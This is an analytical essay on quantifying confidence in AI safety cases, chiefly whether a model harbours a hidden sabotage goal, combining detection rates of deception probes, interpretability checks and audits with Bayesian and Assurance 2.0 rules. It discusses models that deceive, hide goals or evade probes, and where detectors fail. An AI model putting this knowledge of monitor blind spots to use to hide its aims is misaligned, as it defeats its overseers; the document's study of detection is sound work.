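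The *d* in the worked example is a rate per defective model, so neither figure can be used for it. If a developer runs a probe with a 1% false alarm rate on 50,000 conversations, a sound model will set off about 500 alarms, so the developer needs a decision rule for turning alarms into a verdict on the model. For example, people could review every alarm and flag the model if they confirm one. The detection rate to use in Bayes' rule is the rate for the probe and decision rule together. It could be much higher than the rate per response, because a model that often lies gives the probe many chances to detect a lie. It could also be close to zero if the probe cannot detect the kind of lie that model tells.

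Probes often do badly on kinds of deception they were not trained on. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on three kinds in Google's Gemma 3 models: false answers to factual questions, deceptive role-play, and statements that contradict what the model seems to believe. On the factual questions, probes trained on that kind of deception scored at least 0.998. Probes tested on a kind they had not seen scored between 0.147 and 0.874, and the lowest score is far worse than guessing. Training on more varied writing styles made the probes robust to new styles, so some of the fragility comes from narrow training data, but this does not show that a probe will recognise a new kind of deception.

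For the sabotage claim, the most important gap is between lies that researchers request and lies that a model tells unprompted. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector that separated requested lies from truthful responses almost perfectly. At the threshold used, it flagged 9% of the unprompted lies told by an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those told by a 70-billion-parameter model. According to the paper, this is not strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the unprompted lies were subtle. That is a fair defence, but the missed lies still count towards the miss rate.

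### Whether planted defects resemble natural ones

All these rates come from defects that researchers planted deliberately. A developer who applies them to a real model assumes that defects that arise by accident in training are about as easy to find, but there is now direct evidence that the training method greatly affects how easily a defect is found. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to plant the same three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that nearly all models with a given quirk showed it about equally often, then searched for the quirk with several tools that examine a model's internals.

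An investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. When Szablewski and colleagues instead trained a fresh model to imitate the outputs of one that already had the quirk, the rate fell to 16.3%. It was 10.8% when they mixed the quirk into the data from the model's ordinary training, a method they consider more realistic. They suspect that the usual methods leave traces because the training text is stylistically unnatural, and that imitation removes those traces. These figures come from the easier version of the task, where the tool can compare the model with a version from before the quirk was added. A developer auditing a frontier model often has no such version.

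A damaged model organism can also make a tool look worse than it would on a healthy model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a behaviour often damages a model's general abilities. The researchers applied the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, to 19 of the organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The lens recovered the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). On balance, the evidence suggests that common methods of planting defects make them too easy to find, but no one can yet give a correction factor for turning a planted detection rate into a natural one.

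Deception has a further problem, which is that people disagree about which examples are real. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a deliberate attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They identify three reasons:

- **Reflex.** A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably learned a response to a name. It need not be trying to make Alice believe anything.
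- **Role-play.** In one test, a model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it wrote the scene like fiction, with descriptions of its posture and voice.
- **Changed beliefs.** When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to talk out of this. It may have believed what it was saying, in which case it was not lying.

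Bad labels can make a measured detection rate too low or too high. If a check finds 90% of real deceivers, but 30% of the models labelled deceptive in the test set only look deceptive and the check rightly ignores them, the measured rate will be 63%. A rate that is too high is more dangerous for a safety argument. Kumar found that in 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples in one dataset, the model had been told to lie but gave the correct answer anyway. The probes scored these examples as highly as the real lies, so they may have been detecting the instruction to lie, which a model with its own hidden aim would not receive.

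Studies of lie detection in people have a similar weakness. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) estimates that accuracy may be 5.7 percentage points higher in studies where nobody could verify who was lying.

Smith and colleagues considered several ways around the labelling problem, including fine-tuning a known belief into a model, and expected most to run into similar difficulties. They claim that nobody can currently test whether a detector works on strategic deception, not that detectors will fail on it.

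Cooney and colleagues responded by checking directly whether seven families of existing model organisms held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about, and found little evidence that most of them did. They then trained 13 new ones that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One, for example, reasons that the user is female and uses feminine grammar when it translates into French, but claims not to know the user's gender when asked. For the three detectors that do not read the reasoning, median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) fell from 0.81–0.85 on lies that researchers had asked for to 0.50–0.65 on these new models, where 0.50 is chance.

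A fourth detector, which reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they believed. They acknowledge that this is circular, because proving that a model believes one thing and says another already requires detecting a lie. The test set can therefore contain only lies that some method can detect. They conclude that present detectors cannot support confident claims about a model's beliefs, though the detectors may still be useful alongside other tools.

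In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) had better results with the same kind of organism. They trained probes on 163,016 labelled transcripts to detect statements that a model believes to be false, regardless of its intent. They then tested the probes on two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. One model had that goal and the other had been trained to have a different one, so the same denial was a lie from the first and true from the second. Their strongest probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

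This is good evidence that a model's internals can contain information that its answers do not, since nobody could have told the two denials apart by reading them. It also suggests that the poor results of Cooney and colleagues were largely due to the particular probes and their training data. But Smith and colleagues had already discussed targeting known falsehoods and pointed out that a researcher still has to establish what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues can do this because other researchers trained the goals into the models. The 94% is a detection rate for planted goals, so a developer who uses it for a goal that arose naturally has to argue that the model would represent both in the same way.

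### Why coverage is harder to measure

Researchers can plant only the kinds of defect they have thought of, and they choose how many of each to plant, so these experiments cannot supply the probabilities needed to calculate coverage. They also cannot sample natural sabotage aims and count how many the check can reach, because they have no collection of confirmed cases.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by measuring *c* and *d* together. For a single clean result, Bayes' rule uses only their product, *cd*, which is the share of all defects that the check would find. The share of planted defects found would estimate *cd* if they were a fair sample of natural defects, but they are not, so the assessor has to judge how real defects arise and weight each kind of planted defect accordingly. An assessor who thinks a natural aim would be as easy to read as the average trained organism in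 *The Model Organism Lottery* would use the measured rate of 41.1% for *cd*, and with no false alarms a clean result would lower a doubt of 10% to 6.1%. One who thinks it would be more like the quirks mixed into ordinary training would use the experiment's rate for those, 10.8%, and the doubt would fall only to 9.0%.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) illustrates the difference between coverage and detection rate. Probes caught 96–100% of models that knew their behaviour was harmful and hid it, but failed on models that had come to believe their own justifications, because those models lack the sign of internal conflict that the probes rely on. If an assessor thinks 60% of possible sabotage aims would be of the hidden, knowing kind, the probe's coverage is at most 60%, however high its detection rate on that kind.

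Smith and colleagues explain that a probe can detect deception in new cases, and so have high coverage, only if something consistent happens inside the model whenever it deceives. They give the extreme example of a model that is an enormous table of stored answers, some of which might be deceptive. A probe trained to recognise a few of the deceptive answers could not recognise the rest. Language models are not like this, but Smith and colleagues think it is an open question how consistent the models' internal signs of deception are, and they expect simple, reflexive deception to work differently from case to case.

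Nobody can measure coverage directly, and the figures that interpretability researchers already report may be poor substitutes. Three such figures come from Anthropic's work on its own models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), sparse autoencoders reproduced at least 65% of the variance in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also reports that the model could list every London borough, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), circuit tracing gave the researchers a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

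None of these quantities is *c*. A rarely active aim contributes almost nothing to the variance, so variance explained barely reflects whether the features capture it. The share of known concepts with a feature of their own is closer to what an assessor wants, but it covers only concepts someone can list, such as boroughs, and not a hidden aim. A feature may also exist without helping anyone find the defect, as with the AuditBench model that cheated on programming problems. Across AuditBench, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, and Szablewski and colleagues left them out of their main results because they provided so little valid signal.

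The share of prompts that researchers can explain could overestimate or underestimate a check's coverage. Suppose researchers can explain 25% of prompts overall, and a sabotage aim affects the model's processing of 20 of the prompts they examine. If each of those 20 has an independent 25% chance of yielding a usable explanation, the chance that at least one does is 99.7%, so coverage of that aim would be far higher than 25%. But if the aim itself makes those prompts hard to trace, the chance could be close to zero.

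Planted defects can still put an upper limit on coverage. If a check misses every example of one kind of defect in a reasonable number of well-made models, the assessor has grounds to treat that kind as undetectable by the check and subtract its probability from *c*. Success with other kinds is less informative, because it doesn't show how much of the probability belongs to kinds nobody has planted.

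## Passing confidence up an assurance argument

An estimate of coverage and detection rate gives the assessor a number for one check. The assurance case contains many other claims, so the assessor also needs a rule for turning confidence in the parts into confidence in the whole. Assurance 2.0, the method of Bloomfield and Rushby, offers several such rules. Depending on the rule, the two clean results in the worked example remove between 6% and 81% of the original doubt.

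### Soundness first, probabilities afterwards

An assessor using Assurance 2.0 decides whether an argument is sound, yes or no, before assigning any probabilities. In each step, the parent claim must be true if the subclaims and the sideclaim are all true. Reviewers also look for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a step or a piece of evidence might be wrong. The developer must answer each defeater or show that its risk is negligible. An argument passes if no credible new information would change the verdict. Bloomfield and Rushby then use probabilities to compare arguments, find weak spots and decide how much effort a given level of risk deserves.

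Assessors first test whether the evidence has enough weight to be accepted. One common measure of weight is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, inverted so that a higher value favours the claim. If a check has no false alarms, the inverted ratio for a clean result is 1 divided by the miss rate, which is 1.6 for the interpretability check and 3.3 for the behavioural audit. Once the assessors accept the evidence, they pass a different quantity up the argument, the probability of the claim given the evidence.

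Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, point out that the second quantity may be high only because the assessor was already confident. The 93.4% confidence after a clean interpretability result, for example, is mostly the 90% that the assessor began with. The weight of the evidence therefore also has to cross some threshold, which Bloomfield and Rushby leave to the assessors. A reviewer could reasonably decide that a ratio of 1.6 is too low, and the interpretability check would then add nothing to the assurance case.

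Developers who write an assurance case for an existing system have to discover why it is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby's more basic doubt about AI, raised in 2022, was that this may be infeasible for machine learning, because such systems lack the structure and design that could supply the reasons. They suggest instead placing the system in an architecture whose safety depends little on trusting it. Interpretability research is partly an attempt to find these reasons after training, so the objection will weaken if that research succeeds.

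### The rules and their conditions

In 2022 Bloomfield and Rushby proposed two rules for calculating confidence in a parent claim that needs all its subclaims. Under the first, the doubt in the parent is at most the sum of the doubts in the subclaims, because the parent can fail only if at least one subclaim fails. This holds whether or not the subclaims are independent. Under the second, which assumes independence, confidence in the parent is the product of the confidences in the subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby expected any good estimate to lie between the two results.

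Both rules give very low confidence for large arguments. A step with three subclaims and a sideclaim, each at 99%, gives 96% by either rule. With four layers of such steps, and 99% confidence in everything at the bottom, the product rule gives less than 8% at the top and the sum of doubts gives zero. Both rules depend only on the confidence values at the bottom, so the shape of the argument makes no difference.

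For these reasons, Bloomfield and Rushby withdrew both rules for general use in December 2025. They kept the product for steps in which each subclaim builds on the one before, and they still recommend both rules as a supplementary way to find weak points.

Their newer rules start from *concerns*, which are scenarios in which the parent claim would be false. A rectangle represents all the concerns, and each concern has an area in proportion to its probability. Each subclaim eliminates the concerns in one region of the rectangle. The logical stage still requires every subclaim to be true, but confidence now depends on the total area that the subclaims cover. That area depends on whether their regions overlap, lie apart or sit one inside another.

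The table gives all the rules for three subclaims, where *p* is the confidence in a subclaim and *q* = 1 − *p* is the doubt. The last column uses Bloomfield and Rushby's example, with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| Rule | Confidence in the parent claim | When it applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃), or 0 if this is negative | The parent needs every subclaim, and their dependence is unknown | 55% |
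| Product of confidences | *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ | The parent needs every subclaim, and they are independent | 61.2% |
| Conditional chain | *p*₁ × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) | Each subclaim builds on the ones before | 76.1%, if the conditional probabilities are 89% and 95% |
| Weighted average | *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ | Each subclaim deals with a separate part of the problem, and the weights add up to 1 | 86.5%, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% |
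| Maximum | The largest *p* | The strongest subclaim eliminates everything that the others do | 90% |
| Product of doubts | 1 − *q*₁ × *q*₂ × *q*₃ | Each subclaim deals with the whole problem, and their doubts are independent | 99.7% |

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the product of doubts with a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. The developer tests the program and runs static analysis, which examines the code without executing it. If the two methods fail independently, static analysis eliminates the same share of concerns whether or not testing has already eliminated some. Confidences of 95% and 90% leave doubts of 5% and 10%, which multiply to a combined doubt of 0.5%.

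The weighted average suits an argument that divides a problem into parts. For a system with two hazards, a developer might write one subclaim about each hazard occurring alone and a third about everything else, including both hazards occurring together. Confidence in each subclaim applies only within its own part. If the parts carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence in their subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, overall confidence is 90.5%.

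Taking the maximum is the cautious choice when an assessor cannot show that diverse evidence is independent. Bloomfield and Rushby see little other use for it, because evidence that eliminates nothing new would not normally belong in the argument.

Under every newer rule, the assessor multiplies the result by the confidence in the sideclaim. The assessor may also apply an adjustment factor for the strength of the reasoning. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* criticises this factor as subjective and hard to reproduce.

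### The rules applied to the worked example

In the worked example, the concerns are the 100 defective models in every 1,000. Taken separately, the clean results from the interpretability check and the behavioural audit remove 36% and 70% of the original doubt. Putting those shares into the rules gives:

| Rule | Share of original doubt removed | Doubt left among models that pass | Meaning of the share |
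|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 6% | 9.5% | Both would flag at least this many defective models |
| Product of confidences | 25% | 7.7% | Both would flag this many if they are independent |
| Maximum | 70% | 3.2% | At least one would flag this many or more |
| Product of doubts | 81% | 2.1% | At least one would flag this many if they are independent |

The third column rescales the result because the 900 sound models all pass. For example, if the rule removes 81% of the doubt, 19 defective models remain among the 919 that pass.

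The last column shows why the withdrawn rules do badly here. They measure how often both the check and the audit would find the defect. But the developer would hold back a model if either one flagged it, so the rules should measure how often at least one of them would find the defect. Under the sum of doubts, adding a clean interpretability result to a clean audit raises the doubt from 3.2% to 9.5%, although a clean result from a second check that gives no false alarms should not make the assessor more worried.

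The 6% and the 70% are both Fréchet bounds, the extreme values a joint probability can take when only the separate probabilities are known. The 81% assumes independence, which nothing in the example establishes. The weighted average does not apply either, because the check and the audit look for the same defect and 36% plus 70% exceeds 100%. An assessor who averaged them anyway would get 53%, again less than the 70% for the audit alone.

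### Counting the prior twice

In the calculation above, the confidence in each subclaim is the share of the original doubt that its evidence removes. Someone following Bloomfield and Rushby's instructions might instead use the doubt that remains after each result alone, which is 6.6% after a clean interpretability result and 3.2% after a clean audit. Multiplying these gives 0.2%, while Bayes' rule gives 2.1% from the same evidence and the same assumption of independence.

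The smaller figure is wrong because it counts the prior twice. The 6.6% and the 3.2% both include the assessor's initial belief that only one model in ten has the defect, so multiplying them applies that belief a second time. Suppose the developer runs two checks that examine no part of the network. Each leaves the doubt at 10%, but multiplying these doubts gives 1%, and a third useless check would lower the result to 0.1%.

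To combine the two results correctly, the assessor can multiply the odds after each result and divide by the prior odds:

odds after both = (odds after check × odds after audit) / prior odds

This gives 0.0711 × 0.0333 / 0.1111 = 0.0213, or a doubt of 2.1%.

Bloomfield and Rushby's text makes the mistake easy to make. They tell assessors to use the probability of the claim given the evidence as the confidence at the bottom of the argument, and repeat this in their conclusion. In their example about unreachable code, an assessor is "95% confident" after testing and 90% confident after static analysis, and multiplies the two doubts. A reader would naturally take those figures to be beliefs that include the prior.

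Their diagrams support the other reading. The area of a region in them is the share of concerns that the evidence eliminates, and they describe static analysis as covering a portion of the whole "doubt space". They also write that removing *x*% of the doubt adds *x*% to confidence. If *x*% is a share of the doubt, this is true only when doubt starts at 100%. But an assessor who starts at 100% doubt cannot use Bayes' rule to lower it, whatever the evidence.

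The size of the error depends on the assessor's prior doubt. If the assessor reached both the 95% and the 90% from a prior doubt of 50%, Bayes' rule gives a combined doubt of 0.6%, close to the 0.5% in the example. If the prior doubt was 20%, the correct figure is 2.3%. The error is therefore largest for an assessor who already thought the system was probably safe, as in the sabotage example.

### Where the gap in coverage goes

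The interpretability check covers only 40% of the ways the defect could be present. An assurance argument can record that gap in a sideclaim or a partition.

Suppose the developer argues that the model has no sabotage goal because it has none of the kinds of sabotage goal that the check can detect. This step needs a sideclaim that the check can detect every kind. The developer knows that the sideclaim is false, so the step fails the logical stage and gets no confidence, however good the detection rate. In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby say that on a strict approach an assessor would also give zero confidence to a claim marked "something missing", although their software allows manual adjustment. Zero confidence here means that the argument gives the claim no support, not that the model certainly has the goal.

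A partition makes the gap explicit. The developer divides the possible sabotage goals into two groups, giving a weight of 40% to those the check can reach and 60% to all others. If the check is the only evidence, the weighted average is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 0 = 36%, which is coverage times detection rate. The arithmetic is correct, but a developer following Assurance 2.0 would not reach this calculation, because nothing supports the subclaim about the other goals and the argument is therefore unsound.

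The behavioural audit can fill that hole. Suppose that it misses 30% of defects in both parts, and that it is independent of the interpretability check for defects within the check's reach:

| Part | Weight | Evidence | Share of doubt removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals the check can reach | 40% | Check and audit | 97% |
| Everything else | 60% | Audit alone | 70% |
| Whole | 100% | | 81% |

The total is the same 81% as before, but the argument is easier to challenge. It has no false sideclaim, because "everything else" makes the two parts complete by definition. It also shows that about 94% of the remaining doubt concerns goals that only the audit could have found. Reviewers can ask whether the audit alone is strong enough to support the subclaim about those goals, and if they decide it isn't, the argument still fails.

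The developer could instead claim only that the model has no sabotage goal of a kind the check can reach. This narrower claim can pass the logical stage if reviewers accept the evidence. Confidence in it is 99.6%, but it was already 96% before the check ran. The 99.6% figure also leaves out sabotage goals of kinds the check cannot reach, which still have a 6.2% probability. A decision-maker who wants to know whether the model will sabotage anything needs both the 99.6% and the 6.2% figures.

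Bloomfield and Rushby also allow developers to record a gap as a *residual concern*, meaning a problem the developers have chosen not to eliminate. The developers must then show that the likelihood of having misjudged the concern, combined with its worst consequences, falls below a threshold. That would be hard to show if there were a 6.2% chance that a powerful model had a sabotage goal.

### When a sideclaim is only probably true

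So far the sideclaim has been known to be false. If it is probably true, the argument may pass, and the assessor multiplies the confidence in the argument by the confidence in the sideclaim. This can produce strange results, as in the example about unreachable code, where Bloomfield and Rushby suppose 90% confidence that testing and static analysis are independent enough. Multiplying 99.5% by 90% gives 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% that testing gave alone, although they take it to show that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low.

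The multiplication treats the parent claim as false whenever the sideclaim is false. But if static analysis only repeats what testing found, the assessor still has the test results, and the maximum rule gives 95%. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

The same thing happens with a completeness sideclaim. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that an interpretability check can reach every kind of sabotage goal, and thinks that otherwise it reaches none. If it reaches them all, a clean result lowers the doubt from 10% to 1.1%. Multiplying 98.9% by 90% gives 89% confidence, so the doubt rises from 10% to 11% after a clean result.

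Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula elsewhere in the report that avoids this. It estimates overall risk by adding the risk if the argument is correct, weighted by confidence in the argument, to the risk without the argument, weighted by doubt about the argument. With doubt about the claim in place of risk, this gives 0.9 × 1.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.0%. Bayes' rule gives 2.1%, because the clean result makes it slightly more likely that the check reaches nothing. An assessor who wants the probability that the claim is true should use this kind of average. Plain multiplication gives a lower limit on confidence, which can be very low.

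### Seven components at 99.3%

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues applied the two older rules to part of a published safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that if someone used AI for a new kind of attack, the developer would detect it and take the model offline within seven days. It had three subclaims:

- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
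- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting an attack.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false.

Each subclaim had its own evidence and sideclaim, and a further sideclaim linked the three subclaims to the parent claim, making seven components. With probabilities chosen for illustration, the product rule gave a confidence of about 20% and the sum of doubts gave zero. Barrett and colleagues then calculated that, to reach 95% overall, every component would need a confidence of 99.27% under the product rule or 99.29% under the sum of doubts. They expect this to be extremely difficult to achieve, and the seven components are only a fragment of a full safety case.

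Contrary to the paper, the sum of doubts does not require the claims to be independent. The probability that at least one thing goes wrong can never exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. The paper's 99.29% is therefore enough for any pattern of dependence, although a lower figure might do if the doubts overlap.

Bloomfield and Rushby returned to this example in 2025 and treated it as a conditional chain. Confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% in the three subclaims still give 21.8%, which they call exact because the wording already makes some of the subclaims conditional on earlier steps. That claim is too strong, because the second subclaim is conditional only on the developer detecting *an attack*. The chain needs the probability of the second subclaim given the first, which is that monitoring detects every new attack within a day. Barrett and colleagues point out that all three subclaims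 may depend on the same team and budget. Learning that the monitoring is excellent would then make an assessor more confident in the other two, so the true figure could be higher than 21.8%.

Withdrawing the old rules therefore does not make the 95% target much easier to reach. If a claim needs seven things to be true, the doubts accumulate under any valid rule. The requirement on each item falls sharply only when the seven are alternative lines of evidence for the same claim. Under the product of doubts, seven independent items would each need to remove only 35% of the doubt to reach 95%. An interpretability check that removes 36% would be good enough as one of these items, but far too weak as one of seven necessary steps.

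### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

The most detailed criticism of numerical confidence is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by two NASA researchers (Graydon and Holloway, 2016). They examined twelve published methods, reproducing each method's own example where they could and then changing it to see whether the answer stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine methods and had no suitable example for the other three.

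Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng proposed a method in which an argument moves from "hazards A and B have been eliminated" to "the system is safe". In their most relevant case, Graydon and Holloway varied the confidence that the list of hazards was complete. At 99.9%, the method gave 90.0% confidence in safety. At 0.1%, which means near certainty that the list had missed a hazard, it still gave 86.4%.

The cause was a table of probabilities inside the method. Even when the list was incomplete, the table put the probability that the premises were adequate at 80% or 100%, depending on another condition. The method's creators had called the table "very arbitrary" and said that experts should discuss the values in practice. An AI developer could make the same mistake by entering low coverage into a model whose output hardly depends on it.

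Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would reject such an argument at the logical stage, since nobody could judge the completeness sideclaim to be true. If an assessor continued anyway, multiplying the confidences would reduce 90% confidence in the subclaims to almost nothing. (They quote the low figure as 0.01% instead of 0.1%, which does not affect the point.) With 85% confidence that the list is complete, they get an overall confidence of 76.5%.

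This answers the charge of insensitivity well, but it creates the opposite problem. A system does not become unsafe because its hazard list is incomplete. A result near zero makes sense as a measure of how much the argument supports the claim, but Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence as the probability that the claim is true, and the result makes much less sense as that probability.

In other counterexamples, strong evidence hides weak evidence. Graydon and Holloway took a method that scores how well the evidence supports a safety claim, and applied it to a system with 21 hazards. When they changed the evidence about one hazard from good to very bad, the score for overall safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. They then regrouped nineteen of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score dropped to 0.08.

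Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their newer rules are also not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They rely on the logical stage to catch the weak subclaim, because an assessor would not judge it to be true. They call the regrouping problem contrived, arguing that a partition should follow natural divisions and that confidence in the parts should change when the partition changes.

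Weighting the subclaims properly is a better defence. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% have a simple average of 72.5%. If someone replaces the first with ten smaller ones, each still at 95%, the simple average rises to 90.9%. If the ten share the original subclaim's weight, the weighted average stays at 72.5%. The same problem can affect the interpretability check. Dividing its reachable goals into nine kinds and leaving "everything else" as a tenth gives a simple average of 81%, although the check removes only 36% of the doubt. The weights, like coverage itself, have to reflect probability.

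Graydon and Holloway's broader complaint is that hardly anyone has tested whether these methods work. They suggest checking whether different assessors get similar results, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system give similar confidence, and whether systems with higher confidence have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report gives derivations and worked examples but no such tests. Its defence against the published counterexamples is reasonable, but much of it moves the difficult decision to the logical stage, where an assessor has to decide yes or no on an uncertain subclaim.

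### Modelling dependence with a Bayesian network

The rules above cover a few simple relationships between subclaims, but a *Bayesian network* can represent more complicated ones. It is a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain and each arrow shows that one thing affects another. The assessor gives each node a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' states, and software then applies Bayes' rule to the whole network.

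Bloomfield and Rushby build a network for software testing. A faulty specification makes errors more likely in both the software and the test oracle, which decides whether a test result is correct. With their invented numbers, an incorrect system would pass its tests 33% of the time, partly because the oracle is poor. When they require evidence, before testing begins, that the specification is easy to test, the figure falls to 13%.

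For the sabotage example, an assessor could add a node for how well the model hides its goal, with arrows to both the interpretability check and the behavioural audit. Suppose that half of the defective models hide it well:

| Defective models | Check misses | Audit misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal well hidden | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Goal poorly hidden | 38% | 10% | 3.8% |
| Average | 64% | 30% | 24.4% |

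The check and the audit each have the same miss rate as before, but the share of defective models that both miss rises from 19.2% to 24.4%. The doubt remaining after two clean results rises from 2.1% to 2.6%. Without data, a network cannot show how often real checks and audits miss the same defects.

The main objection to this approach is that someone has to supply every number, and Bloomfield and Rushby admit that theirs were "plucked from the air". They still think the exercise helps, because it makes assessors consider how the parts depend on each other and see which numbers matter. Building the network also takes skill. An assurance argument does not contain the dependencies, so software cannot build the network from it automatically, and standard patterns can fail, as in the hazard-list example. Large cases add to the work. Graydon and Holloway note that one method needs twelve nodes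 and nine input probabilities for every step, and a full argument may have thousands of steps. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using a network only for steps whose subclaims have complex dependencies.

### Leaving belief uncommitted

*Dempster–Shafer theory* lets an assessor assign some belief to a model being "sound", some to it being "defective" and the rest to "either". In ordinary probability, an assessor who is 36% sure that the model is sound must be 64% sure that it is defective. The *belief* in a claim is the amount assigned to it, and its *plausibility* is 1 minus the belief in its opposite.

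This suits an incomplete check fairly well. One way to represent the clean interpretability result is to assign 36% to "sound" and leave 64% uncommitted, since the check would have missed that share of defects. The belief that the model is sound is then 36%, and the plausibility is 100%. For the audit, 70% is assigned to "sound" and 30% is left uncommitted. Dempster's rule for combining independent sources multiplies the uncommitted parts, which leaves 19% uncommitted and 81% assigned to "sound".

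The 81% matches the result from the product of doubts and has the same limitation. It measures how much the evidence supports the claim but does not account for how common the defect was to begin with. If the assessor adds the prior as a third source, with 10% on "defective" and 90% on "sound", nothing remains uncommitted, and Dempster's rule gives a doubt of 2.1%, the same as Bayes' rule. The theory is therefore most useful to an assessor who has evidence about the checks but cannot defend any prior, though they cannot say how likely the model is to be defective.

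Bloomfield and Rushby reject the theory for use inside an assurance argument. They accept that it may be a plausible way to judge evidence, but they think it represents logical reasoning poorly, because methods based on it try to assess an argument's soundness, its strength and the challenges to it all at once. They also point out that critics have questioned Dempster's rule and researchers have proposed many alternatives without settling on one. The choice of rule matters most when sources conflict, and the two clean results do not conflict.

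There is also little empirical support for these methods. Graydon and Holloway found one experiment on a method of this kind, in which 31 master's students judged steps in sample arguments on a five-point scale. The method's answers differed from the students' by about as much as the students' own answers differed when they judged the same step twice. Graydon and Holloway call the result encouraging, but the experimenters had used the same students' answers to set the method's parameters, so the agreement may partly reflect that fitting.

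## Conservative Bayesian inference from partial beliefs and failure-free use

The worked example includes 10,000 uses without incident, which none of the methods so far uses as evidence. Bayes' rule could include them if the assessor knew how often a model with the sabotage aim would act on it, but nobody knows that rate. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) assumes whichever rate gives the worst answer. The chance of sabotage on the next use is then at most 3.9 in a million without either clean result. This bound falls to 2.6 in a million with the clean interpretability result, and to 0.8 in a million with the clean audit as well, if the interpretability check and the audit miss defects independently.

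### Searching for the worst prior

A full Bayesian analysis needs a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible value of the pfd, the chance that a system fails on one randomly chosen use. Assessors can seldom defend one. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the trouble this caused at Sizewell B. The plant's software-based protection system originally needed a pfd no worse than one in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. Regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000. At one stage people seemed to argue that anyone reasonably confident in the stricter figure could safely treat the looser one as true. Bishop and colleagues asked whether this argument is ever valid.

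Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) starts from the one or two statements an assessor can defend, such as "I am 99% confident that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.0005". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. CBI updates all of them on the same evidence and reports the worst result.

This is easier than it sounds, because the worst prior concentrates its probability on a few points. A system with pfd *p* has a probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ of surviving *n* independent uses. After *n* uses without failure, the expected pfd is therefore:

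expected pfd = average of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ / average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The expected pfd after *n* failure-free demands is above *φ* exactly when the average of (*p* − *φ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ over the prior is above zero. If the assessor has given a probability to a range of *p* without saying how it is spread within the range, CBI makes this average as large as possible by putting all of that probability on the value in the range where (*p* − *φ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ is largest. Over the whole scale from 0 to 1, that value is (1 + *nφ*)/(*n* + 1), which is close to 1/*n* when *φ* is small. A system with a much higher pfd would probably have failed already, and one with a much lower pfd would be less likely to fail in future.

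Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, prove a general version of this result that also allows for failures during testing. They point out that the assessor believes the original statements, not the worst prior, which is a pessimistic reading of them.

That pessimism can greatly increase the number of failure-free uses required. Under a uniform prior, which treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 uses without failure are enough to show a 99% chance of surviving the next 46. Salako and Muhammad kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of pfd, with boundaries at one in a million and one in 10,000, and used CBI to find the worst prior that fits them. The requirement rose to 46,861 uses. The assessor needs about 42,000 more uses but doesn't have to defend the exact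 shape of the uniform prior.

### A single claim about the failure rate

Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − *x* that the pfd is at most *y*, and the system has not yet run. The worst prior puts probability 1 − *x* on a pfd of exactly *y* and the remaining *x* on a system that fails every time. The chance of failure on the next use is then at most:

(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

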